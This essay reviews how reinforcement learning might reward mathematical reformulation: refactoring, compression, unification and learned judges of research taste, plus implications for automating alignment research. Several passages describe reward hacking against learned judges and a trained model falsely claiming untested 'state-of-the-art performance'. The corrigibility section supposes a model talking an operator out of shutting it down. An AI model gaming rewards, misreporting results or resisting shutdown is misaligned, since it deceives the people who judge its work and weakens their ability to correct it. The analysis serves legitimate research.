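A reward that counts definitions and theorems would score the definition by cases higher than filters. Measuring length, as in the reward for compression, would catch some of these definitions. But a short command can make Lean try the same steps on every case, so covering 512 cases might take very little text.

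The last column gives a better test. Before the model proposes its definition, the developer hides some kinds of approach, such as x approaching a number through fractions only. Once the definition is final, a solver has to add the hidden kinds and prove the usual theorems about them without changing the definition. The reward is the amount of work this saves compared with using the old definitions. A definition by cases saves no work because it doesn't cover a ninth case. Joining the old theorems with "and" saves no work for the same reason.

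A model might also cheat in the opposite direction, by making a definition so general that it is empty. "A limit is any relation between functions and values" covers every hidden case, much as Kitcher's pattern covers every P, but no useful theorems follow from it. The developer should give credit only for the theorems that the solver proves about the hidden cases.

The choice of theorems matters too. The proof of the composition theorem uses none of the three conditions on filters, so a model tested only on that theorem could drop all three and score just as well. But without the condition about overlaps, it would lose a rule that calculus relies on constantly: if two properties each hold for all sufficiently large x, then both hold together for all sufficiently large x. The developer would have to test a broad range of theorems, and this selection would influence which definitions score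 best, as the choice of later problems does when the reward is usefulness.

Some valuable generalizations merge few existing results. Asvin G. describes how Alexander Grothendieck extended topology to new settings, including geometry over finite number systems, by observing that an "open set" need not be a subset. The extension eventually helped mathematicians prove the Weil conjectures. It generalized one concept that already worked well, so there were few duplicates to delete. Nearly all of its value lay in cases that a developer would have had to think to withhold from the model.

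Other connections may never become a single definition. Asvin G. also points out that compactness in topology, finite generation in algebra and properness in algebraic geometry all control something infinite by finite means. Recognizing this can guide a mathematician towards a proof. But a model gets no refactoring reward for noticing the resemblance unless it finds a useful definition that includes all three as special cases.

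### The sphere-packing proofs

In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that an arrangement called the E₈ lattice packs equal spheres as densely as possible in eight dimensions. In March 2024 she and Sidharth Hariharan began a project to formalize the proof in Lean. They also wanted to build definitions and theorems that other projects could reuse. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when an AI system called Gauss finished the formalization in February 2026.

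Math, Inc.'s Gauss took five days and expanded the project from about 20,000 lines of code to 80,000. A further pass reduced it to 60,000, but Hariharan and colleagues report that this clean-up was harder than generating the proof. Gauss then formalized Viazovska's related result for 24 dimensions in two weeks, working from the published paper. According to Math, Inc. (2026), that brought the total to about 200,000 lines.

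Gauss's code for eight dimensions contains many small definitions with few or no theorems about them. People would usually have written their content directly into the proofs. Gauss also repeated similar passages where a person would have extracted a lemma, wrote some proofs hundreds of lines long, and proved special cases of theorems that Mathlib already contains. A reward for introducing definitions might have encouraged the small definitions, but the refactoring reward would not, because they don't replace anything.

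Gauss did sometimes generalize. It proved a result about a broad class of modular forms, the functions central to Viazovska's argument, although the sphere-packing theorem didn't strictly require it. But the team's written plan had already mentioned this result as a natural extension. In another part of the proof, Gauss showed that one can deform paths of a few specific shapes without changing an integral, and the team now hopes to extend the argument to a wider class of paths.

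One would expect these habits from a system rewarded only for proofs that pass the checker, but they could equally come from Gauss's instructions, since Math, Inc. wanted a complete proof. Gauss also relied on definitions and a detailed plan that people had written for the eight-dimensional case, so that case is little evidence of whether it could have come up with good definitions by itself.

The project's members had mixed feelings about the result. According to a Lean community account, Math, Inc. showed them 30 gaps that Gauss had filled, including a version of an integral they had struggled with for months, but later stopped contacting them. They didn't learn why for more than two months. Hariharan told Scientific American that part of the work was meant to become a student's undergraduate thesis. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. conceded that the company hadn't fully considered the consequences,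 and it now works with Hariharan and other experts.

Patrick Massot, an expert on formalized mathematics, warned that AI companies would turn the area into a "giant radioactive wasteland". Bessis, who quotes him, attributes the anger to how mathematicians give credit. They recognize whoever first completes the formalization of a famous theorem, but give almost no credit for cleaning it up afterwards. RLVR gives a model much the same incentive.

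### Canonization

Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician who has worked on large formalization projects, calls the missing work *canonization*. In the passage Bessis quotes, he defines it as turning a one-off formalization into library mathematics that is general, reusable, coherent, efficient and compatible with everything else. He adds that canonization often changes the definitions and sometimes even the theorem. The refactoring reward can allow for this if the model may replace a theorem with a better one that implies it.

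According to *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026), Kontorovich has also discussed automating this work, under the name "auto-canonization". In the spring of 2026, Bessis judged that the best models' ability to do it "barely exceed[s] zero". Models have since improved. The reported 200-fold compression of the Riemann proof in November suggests that length is now less of an obstacle, but a proof can become much shorter without any of its definitions becoming useful elsewhere.

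In an example of canonization from his own research, Bessis wanted to generalize Garside theory, a specialized branch of algebra, by replacing its axioms with slightly weaker ones. Once he had the right definitions, most of the work was adapting each proof in a dozen or so classical papers, which he compares to a giant find-and-replace. He never wrote out the hundreds of pages this required, though a 700-page book by others later supplied many of them. He thinks the hard part was sensing that there should be a theorem of this kind and finding a framework that made it easy to state.

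This is close to the work that the refactoring reward covers, and a model could now do much of the adapting. The developer could also give partial credit while that work is under way. If a model proposes weaker axioms, the checker can quickly report how many of the old proofs still work unchanged and which fail. A model could therefore compare several sets of axioms before working out hundreds of pages of consequences. The share of surviving proofs would only be a guide, though, because keeping the original axioms would score 100%.

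Bessis's best definition, "divided Garside categories", turned out to match the Bökstedt–Hsiang–Madsen subdivision of Connes's cyclic category, a construction from algebraic K-theory. He had been working on symmetry groups and had no reason to look in K-theory. If a formal library contained both constructions, a model could propose that they match, and a proof checker could confirm it. Theorems about either one could then carry over to the other.

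A search for repeated text would probably miss such a match, because the two fields use different vocabularies. Bessis thinks a good language model might have spotted the resemblance while he was still developing the idea. The refactoring reward would encourage a model to look for such links, and wouldn't penalize it if someone else had defined the concept first. But the reward depends on both constructions being formalized in the library, because otherwise there is nothing to merge.

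### AI-assisted libraries

Some mathematicians are less worried about disorganized proofs. In *sloplib*, a discussion on the Lean community's chat server, Kevin Buzzard (2026) asked what would be wrong with letting AI write poor code for theories he needs, with proofs ten times as long as necessary. He is formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which requires a great deal of material on elliptic curves. A good argument for his position is that anyone who applies a theorem needs only its statement, so a clumsy proof does limited harm, though it takes longer to check and is harder to maintain. A clumsy definition affects every theorem that uses it, so a refactoring reward should give more weight to definitions and statements than to the length of proofs.

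People also trusted AI least with definitions. Replying to a question from Buran (2026) on the same server, Michael Rothgang, a Mathlib contributor, wrote in February that AI systems were decent at proving theorems but often did so at the wrong level of generality. He thought it very unclear whether they could help formalize definitions.

A small trial supports a more hopeful view of lemmas. *MathlibLemma* (2026) describes a system for generating "folklore" lemmas, facts that mathematicians take for granted but that are missing from Mathlib. The researchers picked six, tidied their names and proofs by hand, and submitted them to the library. Reviewers accepted three and rejected one as redundant, and the researchers didn't pursue the other two. Six selected lemmas are too few to estimate a success rate, and none of them had to replace existing definitions. The trial does show that, beyond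 correctness, reviewers consider whether a lemma duplicates something, whether it is general enough, and whether its name, location and style fit the library. A program can check some of this, but the right level of generality is largely a matter of judgement. *MathlibPR* (2026) builds a benchmark from such judgements, using Mathlib's decisions on whether to merge proposed changes.

Two research libraries come closer to unification. *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026) reports that building a library with AI assistance gave its authors new insights into how their field fits together, though they say the library doesn't yet meet Mathlib's standard. *GenLimitLib* (2026) covers a young field that studies when a program can learn to generate a language from examples. Papers in this field use different notions and presentations, and formalizing them revealed shared structures that were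 not always obvious. The library puts common definitions in one place and records 34 relations between results in different papers.

People directed the work in both projects, and in *GenLimitLib* they also chose the papers and checked the results, so it's hard to tell how many of the connections a model would have found by itself. A young field would be a good place to find out. A developer could give a model the separate definitions from the papers published so far, have it propose shared ones, and test these on papers that appear later. The hidden cases would come from researchers who had never seen the model's definitions, and the model couldn't have memorized the answer as it could with filters.

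## Rewarding what experts find interesting

Rewards for usefulness, compression and unification all depend on existing mathematics, because they need problems to solve, text to shorten or definitions to merge. An expert can often tell that a definition or a question is promising without any of these. A developer could try to turn this judgement into a reward by writing down the rules that experts seem to follow, or by training a model to predict which work they will find promising.

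### Hand-written rules

AM, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the 1970s, used 243 written rules to choose which concepts to develop (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, 2025). Starting from elementary ideas about sets, it arrived at the natural numbers, multiplication and prime numbers, and conjectured that every number has only one prime factorization.

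In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna questioned whether AM worked as Lenat had described. That same year, Lenat and John Seely Brown argued that AM owed much of its success to Lisp, the programming language in which it wrote its concepts. A small change to a short Lisp program often produces another meaningful mathematical function, so AM was searching among unusually good candidates. If they were right, AM's discoveries are weaker evidence that its 243 rules captured mathematical taste.

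HR, a program that Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh described in 2000, built concepts with a small set of general rules and scored them with simple formulas. Tsoukalas and colleagues list five of these formulas. To see how they work, suppose a program has 50 concepts and has tested them on the numbers from 1 to 20. It built the primes from "divides" in two steps, by counting each number's divisors and then requiring the count to be two. It has since used the primes to build five other concepts.

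| Measure | What it computes | Score of the primes |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Share of concepts with exactly the same examples | 1/50 = 0.02 |
| Parsimony | 1 divided by the number of inputs and outputs | 1 |
| Productivity | Share of concepts whose construction uses this one | 5/50 = 0.1 |
| Applicability | Share of tested cases that are examples | 8/20 = 0.4 |
| Comprehensibility | 1 divided by the number of construction steps | 1/2 = 0.5 |

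As printed, the novelty formula gives higher scores to concepts that duplicate others, so a program using it has to prefer low scores. Worthless concepts can score well on several of the other measures. For example, every number equals itself, so the property of being equal to itself has an applicability of 1. A program can define this property in one step, so its comprehensibility is also 1.

### A reward for rediscovering known concepts

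Tsoukalas and colleagues wanted a program to learn its own scoring formula. They built FERMAT, an environment in which a program develops a mathematical theory step by step. A graph represents the current state of the theory. Its nodes are the definitions, conjectures and theorems found so far, and arrows run from each one to whatever the program built from it. The program can take three kinds of action:

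- It can make a new definition with one of nine rules. One of these adds "there is". It turns "x times z equals y" into "there is a z such that x times z equals y", which means that x divides y.
- It can make a conjecture with one of four rules, for example that one definition implies another.
- It can ask an automatic prover to prove or disprove a conjecture.

The program gets a reward of 1 when it reaches an entity on a fixed list and 0 for anything else. For number theory, the list contains 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook.

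Because most actions earn nothing, the program needs some guidance on what to try. A scoring function I(m, S) estimates how interesting an entity m is within the current theory S, and the program uses these scores to choose its actions. EvoAbstract searches for a good scoring function:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads some of the best scoring functions so far and writes new ones.
2. Each new function guides the program through 16 episodes in FERMAT. The function's score is the average reward.
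3. Every eight rounds, GPT-4o-mini looks for reusable pieces in the best functions and adds them to a library for later rounds.

After 64 rounds, the search returns the best function it has found. Tsoukalas and colleagues compared this with FunSearch, an earlier method that works in much the same way but has no library. The table gives the average number of listed entities that the program reached in 60 seconds when it started from basic arithmetic:

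| How the program scored entities | Listed entities reached | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.44 | 2.23 |
| Applicability | 5.71 | 3.05 |
| Functions written by GPT-4o, without a search | 6.46 | 1.98 |
| Comprehensibility, the best HR measure | 8.55 | 3.22 |
| Best function from FunSearch | 22.41 | 2.68 |
| Best function from EvoAbstract | 23.98 | 10.50 |

The evolved functions did far better than the hand-written ones. But the last two rows are averages over only four runs, and EvoAbstract's results varied so much between runs that its lead of 1.57 over FunSearch could easily be due to chance. FunSearch scored higher from the two other starting points, a smaller set of arithmetic ideas and a finite field. Tsoukalas and colleagues think the library eventually made it hard for the language model to write anything different.

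Even the best functions reached only about 13% of the list on average. One gave too much weight to equality, which filled the theory with redundant statements. Much of number theory also depends on primality, but by the time the program reached the primes, the graph was so large that it got in the way of useful actions involving them.

FERMAT can check whether a program has discovered a good concept only because people had already found the good ones. Its list of textbook concepts works like an answer key in RLVR. A program that reached a valuable concept missing from the list would get no reward, the same as for a pointless one. The scoring function doesn't contain the list, however, so a developer could apply it to unfamiliar definitions. The known concepts would then be examples for learning a more general judgement. Tsoukalas and colleagues scored each function on the same list that had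 guided the search for it, so their results don't show whether such a judgement carries over to another field.

### Which theorems mathematicians single out

Mathematicians also show their judgement by choosing which theorems to highlight. Gangloff studied three kinds of choice in Mathlib. *Marked* theorems appear among the main results in a file's documentation. *Listed* theorems appear on one of four curated lists, including one of 100 famous theorems. *Named* theorems are referred to by name in the documentation, such as Fermat's little theorem. For each kind, Gangloff fitted a weighted sum of features of the statement and proof to predict which theorems people had chosen.

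The measure of success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the predictor gives a theorem people singled out a higher score than one they didn't from the same subfield. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Predictor | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof divided by length of statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
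| Longest chain of results below the theorem | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Later usage | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Language-model judge, reading the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Combined features of statement and proof | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Combined features and judge | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The first row is close to the "interest" score that Aksenov and colleagues proposed. It does better than chance, but no single feature does as well as the combination. Later usage includes how many results use the theorem and how much space the library saves by stating the theorem once, so it resembles the rewards for usefulness and compression. Adding later usage to the combined features changes the AUROC by at most 0.003.

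The judge is a language model that rates, from 0 to 9, how significant each theorem would seem to mathematicians. When it also reads the proof, it does about as well as the combined features on marked and named theorems, and better on listed ones. Gangloff attributes this lead to the judge's knowledge of the canon, the results that people teach and survey. That knowledge would help little with a new concept, which isn't in the canon yet.

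A scorer with an AUROC of 0.78 can also pass far more unmarked theorems than marked ones, because only 3,205 of about 237,000 theorems are marked. If the scores of marked and unmarked theorems follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that keeps 70% of the marked theorems also keeps about 28% of the others, so only about 3% of the theorems above it are marked. Some of the rest may deserve attention too, but a model rewarded for passing this cut-off could get most of its reward from ordinary lemmas.

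Training with GRPO would need the score to make even finer distinctions, because GRPO compares several attempts at the same task. Gangloff tested something similar by having a language model write close variants of 1,467 theorems, such as special cases and weaker versions. The combined features ranked the real theorem above all its variants 33% of the time and the judge 34%, compared with 21% for a random choice. Adding features of the preceding text in the file raised the 33% to 55%. But that text leads up to the theorem people had decided to keep, so a model proposing something new wouldn't have it.

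The weights favour long proofs of short statements, deep chains of earlier results and proofs that draw on several subfields. A model could imitate all of these with needlessly roundabout proofs. The weights also undervalue some basic ideas. In Metamath, another formal library, many named results are elementary laws such as the commutative law. The weights from Mathlib rank these named results below other theorems more often than above them, with an AUROC of 0.416.

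These figures measure what people select, which isn't always what proves fruitful. A theorem may get more attention than an equally good one because its author is well known, and a teacher may include a result because it is easy to prove in class. Gangloff didn't train a model on the score, so the experiment can't show how reliable the score would be as a reward.

### Why definitions are different

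Gangloff's results for theorems don't carry over to definitions. Mathlib's documentation lists 2,735 of its roughly 43,000 definitions as main definitions. The combined features predict these with an AUROC of only 0.609, and the language-model judge does little better than chance, at 0.549. Later usage, which added nothing for theorems, is the best predictor, at 0.677. Weights fitted to theorems have an AUROC of 0.522 when applied to definitions.

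The form of a definition doesn't show how much people will use it either. Gangloff took 7,577 definitions that were in Mathlib in July 2024 and tried to predict which would be among the 10% most used in a later version. Adding features of their form didn't improve predictions that already included their use in 2024. Gangloff therefore suggests that an exploring program keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by its use.

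This is a reason to reward concepts for their usefulness rather than for predicted expert opinion. A developer doesn't have to wait for people to use a definition, because a solver can try it on problems straight away. But usage may have done better partly because of how files are written. A file's main definition is usually what the rest of the file is about, so it will appear often in the file's other results even if nobody elsewhere needs it.

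### Training on citations

RLVR can train a model to judge research by asking it which of two papers has more citations, because the answer can be checked. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) made 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date. A model read the titles and abstracts and received a reward of 1 if it picked the paper with more citations. In the tests, an answer counted as correct only if the model picked the right paper in both of the orders in which the two were shown.

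| Pairs in the test | 30-billion-parameter model before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, all fields | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, mathematics | 79.9% | 89.7% |
| Citations, papers published after the training period | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |

The model improved on review scores even though it trained only on citations, so it must have learned something that reviewers and citing authors both respond to. An author's reputation can't explain all of it. When Tong and colleagues matched papers by author and institution, or by topic, training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points.

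They then used a smaller judge of this kind to reward a second model, which reads a paper and proposes several follow-up ideas. The judge compares every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Unlike the earlier rewards, this one gives a model credit for deciding what to work on next.

For 200 test papers, three strong language models voted on whether the trained or the original model had proposed the idea with more potential impact. The trained model won 81.5% of the time. But a model that Tong and colleagues trained using a judge that hadn't learned from citations still won 73.0% of the time. Two equally good models would each win 50%, so training the judge on citations accounts for 8.5 of the 31.5 points above 50%. No human experts compared the ideas and nobody carried them out, so much of the improvement may come from learning to propose ideas that language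 models rate highly.

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, trained a judge to place ideas in one of five classes by the citations per year of the papers they came from. It chose the right class 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5. They used its predictions to reward a model for proposing ways to reach a given research goal. Language models then compared each proposal with the idea in the original paper and decided whether it was impactful:

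| Evaluator | Judged impactful before training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.66% | 50.58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.60% | 81.80% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.45% | 19.90% |
| Majority vote | 30.66% | 51.66% |

All three evaluators preferred the trained model, so it hadn't just learned one evaluator's quirks. But they disagreed so much about the same ideas that we can't infer from the percentages how many of the ideas are good.

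### Training on rubrics

A rubric, or list of requirements for a good answer, gives a model more detailed feedback than a citation count. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract a research goal and a rubric from each of several thousand papers. The model in training received only the goal and wrote a research plan. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plan, and the reward was mainly the share of rubric items the plan satisfied.

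In a study that took them 225 hours, human experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the machine-learning goals and approved 84% of the rubric items. Their judgments are better evidence than a vote among language models, although nobody carried out the plans. Early versions of the training made the plans much longer, because longer plans are likely to touch on more of the rubric and language-model graders tend to prefer length. Goel and colleagues solved this by limiting the plans' length.

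A model can also earn reward by paraphrasing the question if the question and the rubric come from the same part of a paper. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) took the question from a paper's goal and background and the rubric from its method and experiments. This reduced the share of criteria leaked by the question to 3.7%, compared with 11.9% to 34.1% in existing datasets.

Both methods start with a research goal that someone has already chosen and a paper that has met it. Goel and colleagues explicitly leave judgements of novelty and value to human researchers. Their reward can teach a model to plan research well, but it gives no credit for a better goal. A plan built on a new concept may lose points if the rubric requires features of the original solution.

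### Conservatism and fashion

Citation counts depend on how many people work on a topic. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on a fashionable topic and 2% of them cite a certain paper, while 20 researchers work on a neglected topic and half of them cite another. The first paper gets 20 citations and the second gets 10. Matching papers by field, as Tong and colleagues do, reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, because some topics within a field attract more researchers than others. Kale and colleagues list popularity, institutional advantage and dominant research paradigms among the biases that citations may reflect.

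Training a judge to compare pairs of papers also favours safe ideas. Suppose a bold idea has a 10% chance of getting 1,000 citations and otherwise gets none, while a safe idea always gets 20. The bold idea averages 100 citations, five times as many, but the safe idea wins 90% of the comparisons. A judge trained to pick the winner will therefore choose the safe idea. Tong and colleagues define potential impact by expected citations, but their training labels record only which paper got more. Sorting papers into five citation classes doesn't solve this either, because the bold idea will most likely fall in the lowest class, and papers with 40 and 4,000 citations a year are both in the top class.

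Citation counts can also undervalue concepts, because people stop citing the person who introduced a concept once it is widely used. Most authors who use functions or filters don't cite anyone for them. Other concepts go unnoticed for years, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that papers with delayed recognition may look unpromising in their data. A trained judge returns a score immediately, but it learned from papers published years earlier and may reflect older tastes.

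In mathematics, the people who choose which results to highlight, such as reviewers and compilers of lists, may be just as cautious. Gangloff warns that they may have more conservative tastes than other mathematicians. They may prefer canonical work, work in their own area, or results that are easy to present.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models' research proposals with the papers that human researchers went on to publish in the same area. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models fell well short of the human communities, even when the pool of proposals was up to 17 times larger. They found the directions that people pursued more easily than the concrete approaches. But a good idea that nobody pursued counts as a miss in this test, so a model can lose points for having different taste as well as worse taste.

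### Optimizing against a learned judge

A judge that predicts expert opinion well on existing papers may do much worse once a model is trained to get high scores from it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The bias includes a tendency to give long or flattering answers higher scores.

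Suppose quality and bias vary independently between ideas, each with a standard deviation of 1, and there is no noise. If a model writes 100 ideas and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will average 3.55 above the mean. Half of this comes from quality and half from bias, so the chosen idea is on average 1.77 better than a typical one. Choosing by score therefore still helps, but less than it would without the bias, since a perfect judge would have found an idea 2.51 better.

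Training can do more damage because it changes what the model writes. Adding confident claims is easier than finding a better concept, so further gains in the score may come mostly from bias. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this pattern, in which high scores reflect real quality early in training but mostly superficial features later. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Leo Gao and colleagues in which optimizing a learned reward beyond a certain point lowered the score from a "gold" reward model, which stood in for what people wanted.

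*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a small experiment on legal reasoning that shows the same thing with checkable answers. A model trained on a proxy for quality scored higher on surface features across 84 held-out cases, while its accuracy fell. A separate score designed to detect this behaviour also failed to detect it.

A sample idea from Kale and colleagues suggests how this could happen with research ideas. Their trained model proposes a system for detecting fake faces and writes that it achieves "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", although nobody had built or tested the system. An evaluator judged this idea impactful. One example doesn't show that training caused the claim, but a judge that learned from descriptions of successful papers could easily reward a model for writing that sounds like those descriptions.

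Definitions are probably more exposed to this problem than theorems. An AUROC of 0.549 means that main definitions and other definitions differ in average score by only about 0.17 standard deviations, if both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. For marked theorems, the difference is about one standard deviation. A model trained against such a weak judge of definitions would get little reward for writing better ones and would have many chances to raise its score by exploiting the judge's biases.

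Developers can combine several judges, repair faulty rubrics before training, or drop random rubric items at each step. These measures help less if all the judges share a bias. Developers could also have experts regularly rate a sample of the model's latest ideas, retrain the judge on those ratings, and stop training when the judge's scores rise but the experts' ratings don't. This would take much less of the experts' time than rating every attempt. If each round of training produces 10,000 definitions, for example, they could rate just 100 of them.

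### Comparing the four proxies

The four proxies have different weaknesses:

| Proxy | Cost | Delay | Easiest way to game it | Reach beyond existing concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness on other problems | High, with about 19,600 attempts to detect a two-point gain | None for problems at hand, but years for unforeseen uses | Leaking solutions, or choosing problems that suit the concept | Any concept that helps with the chosen problems |
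| Compression | Low, because a program counts symbols | None once the text exists | Abbreviating boilerplate | Mostly patterns already present in the text |
| Formal unification | Moderate, because the model has to prove the old results again | None for existing results, but longer if new papers supply the hidden cases | Definitions by cases, or renaming | General concepts that include existing definitions |
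| Expert judgement | High for people, low for a trained judge | Years for citations, none for a trained judge | Confident claims and fashionable topics | Any concept or question for people, but a trained judge may favour what resembles past successes |

A trained judge would be a poor filter for choosing which new definitions to put through a more demanding test. Suppose a developer keeps the half of a model's definitions that Gangloff's language-model judge rates highest. Assuming the same bell curves as before, this would keep about 57% of the good ones, compared with 50% for random selection. Filtering by the combined features would keep about 65%. Either filter would halve the amount of testing but discard more than a third of the good definitions.

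Compression and unification are safer filters if the developer uses them only to remove certain kinds of bad definition. A program can reject exact duplicates and definitions that merely rename old ones without predicting what experts will like. A solver can then try the remaining definitions on problems from several fields. Experts would review only the definitions that helped, and could reject any that leak a solution or work only on the chosen problems. This plan would miss concepts that are useful only for other problems, unless experts also reviewed some of the definitions that hadn't helped.

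No such sequence works for a better question, because usefulness, compression and unification all measure progress on mathematics someone has already stated. An expert can see at once that Gomory's question about which squares to remove from a chessboard is more interesting than the original puzzle. The idea generator that Tong and colleagues trained comes closest to earning a reward for such a question, but its judge learned its preferences from questions people had already asked and cited.

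## What the imbalance would mean for research on AI alignment

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, even when the systems become too capable for people to check all their work. AI companies plan to have AI do much of this research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher, which could also work on alignment. If RLVR improves solving more than reformulating, such a researcher would mainly help with alignment problems that someone has already stated.

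In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work succeeds if it improves a number, such as the rate at which a model deceives its users. In ordinary science and mathematics, experiments and proofs settle most disagreements. What he calls conceptual research has neither, so people can judge it only by thinking and arguing about it. One of his examples is the attempt to formalize what an agent is.

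Carlsmith's category of conceptual research is narrower than reformulation. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it, because physicists could test its predictions. The hard cases for alignment are therefore new concepts that nobody can test before relying on them.

### A score for sycophancy and none for corrigibility

Sycophancy, the habit of giving in to a user's mistaken belief, shows what a stated problem in alignment looks like. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, measure progress on a benchmark by the share of the possible improvement that training achieves:

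(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

If a model holds to the truth in 40% of tests before training and 70% afterwards, it has closed half the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any one of them shows no improvement. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.33. Someone had to decide what counts as sycophancy and write the tests, but an agent can then try a hundred training methods without reconsidering the definition.

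Corrigibility has no agreed definition of this kind. Roughly, a system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Suppose we define it only as stopping when someone presses the off switch. Model A stops in all 100 tests, but when it can speak to the operator first, it talks the operator out of pressing the switch 30 times. Model B stops in 95 tests and never tries to influence the operator. Under our definition, A is more corrigible than B, because only stopping after the switch is pressed counts.

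We could also require that the system not influence the operator's decision, which ranks B higher. But then a system would also fail if it warned that switching it off now would cut the power to a hospital. If we allow honest warnings, we have to say when a true statement is manipulative. A developer could build a benchmark for any of these definitions and train models to do well on it, but the scores wouldn't show which definition to use.

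Philosophers also disagree about what it is to have goals. Daniel Dennett's approach lets us ascribe goals to anything whose behaviour we can explain or predict that way, which may include a thermostat. On another common view, an agent's beliefs and intentions must cause its actions, so whether a system has goals depends on what happens inside it. An experiment that answers the question on one view may be irrelevant on the other. Chen and colleagues could study "power seeking" without resolving this disagreement because they defined it as a type of behaviour, such as covertly acquiring something for an advantage the model doesn't need.

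### Ten failures with benchmarks

Chen and colleagues used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and hallucination. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small language model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the trained model and rejected any method that made it significantly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

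For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always helped in an audit that tests a model in simulated conversations. But when agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize. So the researchers' choice of several different benchmarks was part of the solution.

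For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. On the seven failures the researchers worked on, the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result is the best of about 150 methods. The finding that agents did no better when they started from a human idea is more informative.

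The agents mostly stayed close to the existing literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Chen and colleagues then accepted only methods that a language-model judge rated novel enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41, respectively. In the simulated conversations, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

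So the agents could propose more unusual methods than they did by default, which suggests that their default methods were conventional partly because of their instructions. But they were still looking for new ways to raise a fixed score, and none had to check whether the benchmarks measured the right thing.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on that data, the early version scored 65% on the simulated conversations. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The experiment covered only the same ten failures, and most of the researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

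Chen and colleagues note that agents have nothing to optimize when a failure has no benchmark. They suggest building a system that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a test. Such a system could work well for failures that people recognize when they see them. It would help less with corrigibility, because people may disagree about whether the warning about the hospital is a failure.

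### Two research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 questions that no program could score, taken from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One is how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other is how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data that differ from what it expects. For each question, an agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work from 1 to 6.

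They gave the paper on personas a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had handled the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas. But both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small experiments with hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

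Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and found many of the flaws that the experts later pointed out. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but fixing the flaws required a stronger experiment or a different framing of the question.

In the project on tables, the agent changed the question when its detectors failed. It set out to argue that no detector of this kind could exist, an inference that Viet Nguyen, one of the original paper's authors, called "a huge leap". A paper on the new question was easier to finish, but a handful of failed detectors couldn't answer it. A test that counted how often agents change the question would have scored this as reformulating.

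Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about the cause. Their proposed explanations include lack of creativity and premature commitment. Some of the failures were not conceptual. Both agents exceeded the page limit and left more than half of their model budget unspent. A second run of the project on tables, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had most of the same problems, but it spent the full $3,000 in just over two days and found a realistic dataset.

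The study is also small. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Some members of the core team disclose as a possible bias that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The agents had to submit a paper whatever they found, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Stronger models have since appeared, and the team plans to test some of them.

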